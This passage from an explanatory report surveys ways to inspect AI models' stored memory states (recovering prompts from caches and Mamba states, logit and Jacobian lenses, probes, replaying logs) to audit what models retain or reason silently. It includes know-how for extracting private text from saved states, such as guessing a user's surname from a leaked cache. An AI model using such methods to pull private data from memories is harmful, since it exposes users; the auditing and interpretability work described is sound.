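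Most mistakes involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma, whose vectors lie close to those of other tokens. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, so the parts of a prompt that people most want to keep private may be the easiest to extract.

### When one state stands for many tokens

Neither search method carries over directly to compressed memories, because both identify one token before moving to the next. Each memory vector in the Recurrent Memory Transformer (RMT) of Bulatov and colleagues can depend on every token in its segment, so an inspector would have to guess the whole segment at once. Even if every possible segment produced different memory vectors, that would not give an efficient way to find the right segment. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open the similar problem of recovering a prompt from its last hidden state alone.

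MemoryLLM's pool falls between a full set of hidden states and a few memory tokens, since it keeps vectors for only the second half of each 512-token chunk and later deletes some of them at random.

Recurrent states present a different obstacle because the model may have overwritten the information. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), a single token can nearly reset the state of a Mamba layer. Information about earlier text may then remain only in other layers' states, if at all. A token-by-token search might still recover the text if it had a copy of the state after every token, but a saved session normally contains only the final state.

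An inspector can train a decoder instead of searching. Hossain, Logan and colleagues did this with two copies of Mamba in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025). The first copy, with frozen weights, read a text. The second started from the first copy's final state, including the recent inputs saved for its convolution, and learned to reproduce the text. The researchers trained a separate decoder for each of seven text lengths, from 4 to 256 tokens, and scored the reconstructions with ROUGE F1, which measures overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 100.

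The smallest model, with 130 million weights, scored 98.6 on texts of four tokens, 85.0 on texts of 128 and 66.6 on texts of 256. Larger models generally did better. Scores also varied widely with the kind of text. At 256 tokens, the smallest model scored 69.7 on web pages, 41.6 on mathematics problems and 0.5 on random sequences of numbers. In news articles, the decoder left out 50.8% of numbers and 35.8% of tokens in the names of organisations. With a model of 1.4 billion weights, these rates fell to 22.7% and 12.3%.

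These figures understate what the states contain if the decoder misses stored information. The smallest model's state has about 590,000 numbers, which is ample space for 256 random numeric tokens. Mamba may have failed to store them, or the decoder, which had trained on ordinary text, may have been unable to read them. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate these explanations. They also describe the effect of position inconsistently. In the text, they write that the decoder omitted tokens at the start of a passage up to six times as often as those at the end, but in the caption to the relevant chart, they write that later positions had more errors.

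A trained decoder can also return a plausible but wrong detail. One reconstructed the number 42 as 57. Słowikowski and Majewski's check should help here too. The inspector can run the decoded text through the original Mamba model and compare the resulting state with the stored one. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a similar decoder for RMT's memory tokens or MemoryLLM's pool.

### Projecting a vector onto the vocabulary

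Even without recovering a whole text, an inspector can look for words associated with a vector. At the end of its computation, a language model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies this last step to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector. Suppose h is (2, 1) after rescaling, and the rows of W_U for "soccer" and "rugby" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are then 2 and 1. If these were the only words in the vocabulary, the lens would give "soccer" a probability of 73%.

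The logit lens works best in late layers, because earlier ones may represent the same word in a different direction. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which revealed the unspoken "nine" and "seven" in Claude's arithmetic, corrects for this. As *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it, the researchers measured how a small change to the hidden state in layer ℓ affects the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for that layer:

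J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

The lens therefore picks up words the model is inclined to write later, as well as the next word. It showed that Claude had noticed a bug in some code, and that it had recognised search results as an attempt to plant instructions. But in about the first third of the layers, the results were mostly noise. The tuned lens, an older method that learns to predict the model's output from each layer, tended to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

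A word's absence from the lens output is weak evidence that the model isn't using the corresponding information, as one of Anthropic's experiments shows. Claude read the same passage after seeing one of two questions. When the question asked when the events took place, "past" appeared in the lens output while Claude read the passage. When the question asked only for the next word, "past" never appeared, although Claude still used the information to continue correctly in the past tense.

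The choice of lens can also change the result. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows this in Huginn-3.5B, a model that runs the same four blocks of layers repeatedly before it produces each token. The researchers gave the model short arithmetic problems and told it to write only the answer. They read its hidden states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which first passes a state through the model's last two blocks. For the state after the fourth block, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits. For the state after the first block, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification".

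Lu and colleagues then looked for step-by-step calculation in 67 problems that the model had solved. If the model worked out 2 × 3 + 1 in two steps, the 6 should become prominent before the 7. They found no such sequence, as both numbers quickly became more prominent in the early repetitions. They note that this doesn't rule out hidden reasoning, which may be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect.

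These lenses were made for hidden states within one context, and they suit some stored memories better than others. They should be easiest to apply to MemoryLLM's pool, which contains hidden states from known layers. RMT's write vectors come from the final layer, but the model never learns to predict a word from them. Keys, values and recurrent matrices have a different form from hidden states, so an inspector would have to let the model read them and then apply a lens to the resulting hidden states.

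### Probes and verbal decoders

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a fact from hidden states. It tests only for that fact, which researchers choose in advance, whereas a lens can return any word in the vocabulary. To find out whether a memory contains the inference that a user reads Portuguese, researchers would save states from many conversations with users whose languages they know, train the probe on some of those states and test it on the rest.

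A successful probe may detect only something that often accompanies the fact, such as mentions of Lisbon. Even a probe that detects the fact itself doesn't show that the model uses it. If the probe fails, the fact may still be present in a form that a simple classifier can't read, or the researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or used too few examples. Under Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information, a failed probe is evidence only about predictors of the same kind.

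A verbal decoder turns vectors into sentences. The Mamba decoder's output is simple to check because researchers can compare it with the original text. They can't do this for a conclusion that was never written down. A decoder trained on explanations that people or other models made up may learn to give a believable account of any vector. Researchers can test an account by altering the part of the memory that supposedly holds the conclusion. If the account is right, the change should alter both the decoder's description and the model's behaviour. If the decoder doesn't mention a fact, the memory may lack it, or the decoder may never have learned to describe facts of that kind.

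### Questioning the model with its memory loaded

The model that wrote a memory can usually read it, so an inspector can load the memory into that model and ask what the memory contains. Using a copy is best, since the questions may update the memory.

Running the model on a stored state recovers the content very well when the state is a vector optimised to reproduce one text, as in the capacity study of memory tokens. *Memory Tokens* (2025) adds such a vector to a frozen model's vocabulary as a new token, and anyone who has the vector can run the model to get the text back. The content of a memory that RMT writes in a single pass may be much harder to recover this way.

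A model may be unable to report some of the information it holds. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a variant of the test in which Claude silently thought of a sport, with other categories added. The researchers split each concept's vector into a part that the Jacobian lens could read, typically 6% to 7% of the total variance, and the remainder. They then tried to replace Claude's choice with a different item, using one part or the other at equal strength. The new item was among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the readable part and 5% with the remainder. The remainder still carries information about the concept, but asking the model questions is unlikely to reveal it.

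Questions can also fail because the model doesn't find what it has stored, as happened with MemoryLLM's pool. *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates storage failures from retrieval failures in text-based memories. Its agents helped 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts that the tasks never named directly. Another model then tried to reconstruct those facts, once from the whole memory and once from the five entries that the memory system retrieved for each question. Recovery averaged about 0.6 on a scale from zero to one with the whole memory, and was lower with the retrieved entries. For poorly recovered facts, the researchers also checked whether the user had ever revealed them. The agents completed nearly all their tasks even without a memory, so completing a task was not evidence that an agent had remembered anything.

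Nobody can read a latent memory from beginning to end in this way, so when the model fails to answer, an inspector can't easily tell whether the fact was never stored or the model couldn't find it. A correct answer may also be a guess. To check, the inspector can repeat the question with an empty memory and with another user's memory, as Chae did with unrelated hidden states.

### Replaying the log and comparing the results

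With the log and the weights, an inspector can compute a new state S′ and measure its distance from the stored state S:

d = ‖S − S′‖

Even when the log is complete, a distance of exactly zero is unlikely, because rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is too small to change the larger number, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors, software versions or numbers of simultaneous requests can change the order of additions inside a model. The inspector should therefore replay the same log several times, on hardware as close as possible to the original, to see how much d varies when the text stays the same. Replaying the log with a sentence removed then shows how much a real difference in the text changes the state.

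Rounding matters more when using a memory involves selecting between near-equal options. If two stored vectors have almost the same relevance score, a tiny rounding error can change which one the model retrieves, and everything computed afterwards may differ. Huginn also starts its repeated computation from a random vector, so exact replay requires that vector or the seed.

A close match is evidence that the state came from the log, although a recurrent state may retain nothing from an early message. A mismatch has many possible causes, including an edited log, different weights, a misplaced segment boundary or unrecorded input.

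An inspector can also use replay to test a guess about missing text. In the KV-Repurpose leak, the saved cache covered a document but not the user's surname, which came before it. Someone with the weights, the document and a list of 100 surnames could compute the document's cache once with each surname before it and see which result was closest to the saved cache. The same approach should work for memory tokens and recurrent states if the missing text left a measurable trace and the inspector knows the rest of the input. It doesn't need a decoder, but it can only find an answer that is on the list.

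Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose that the surrounding software write a tamper-evident record at every transfer of state to show which state an agent was using. Each record would identify the session, the memory snapshot and the server's cache where these apply. Even with these records, deleting a single item is difficult because a merged state has no separate entry to remove. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, also warn that a deleted record can survive in other stored data derived from it.
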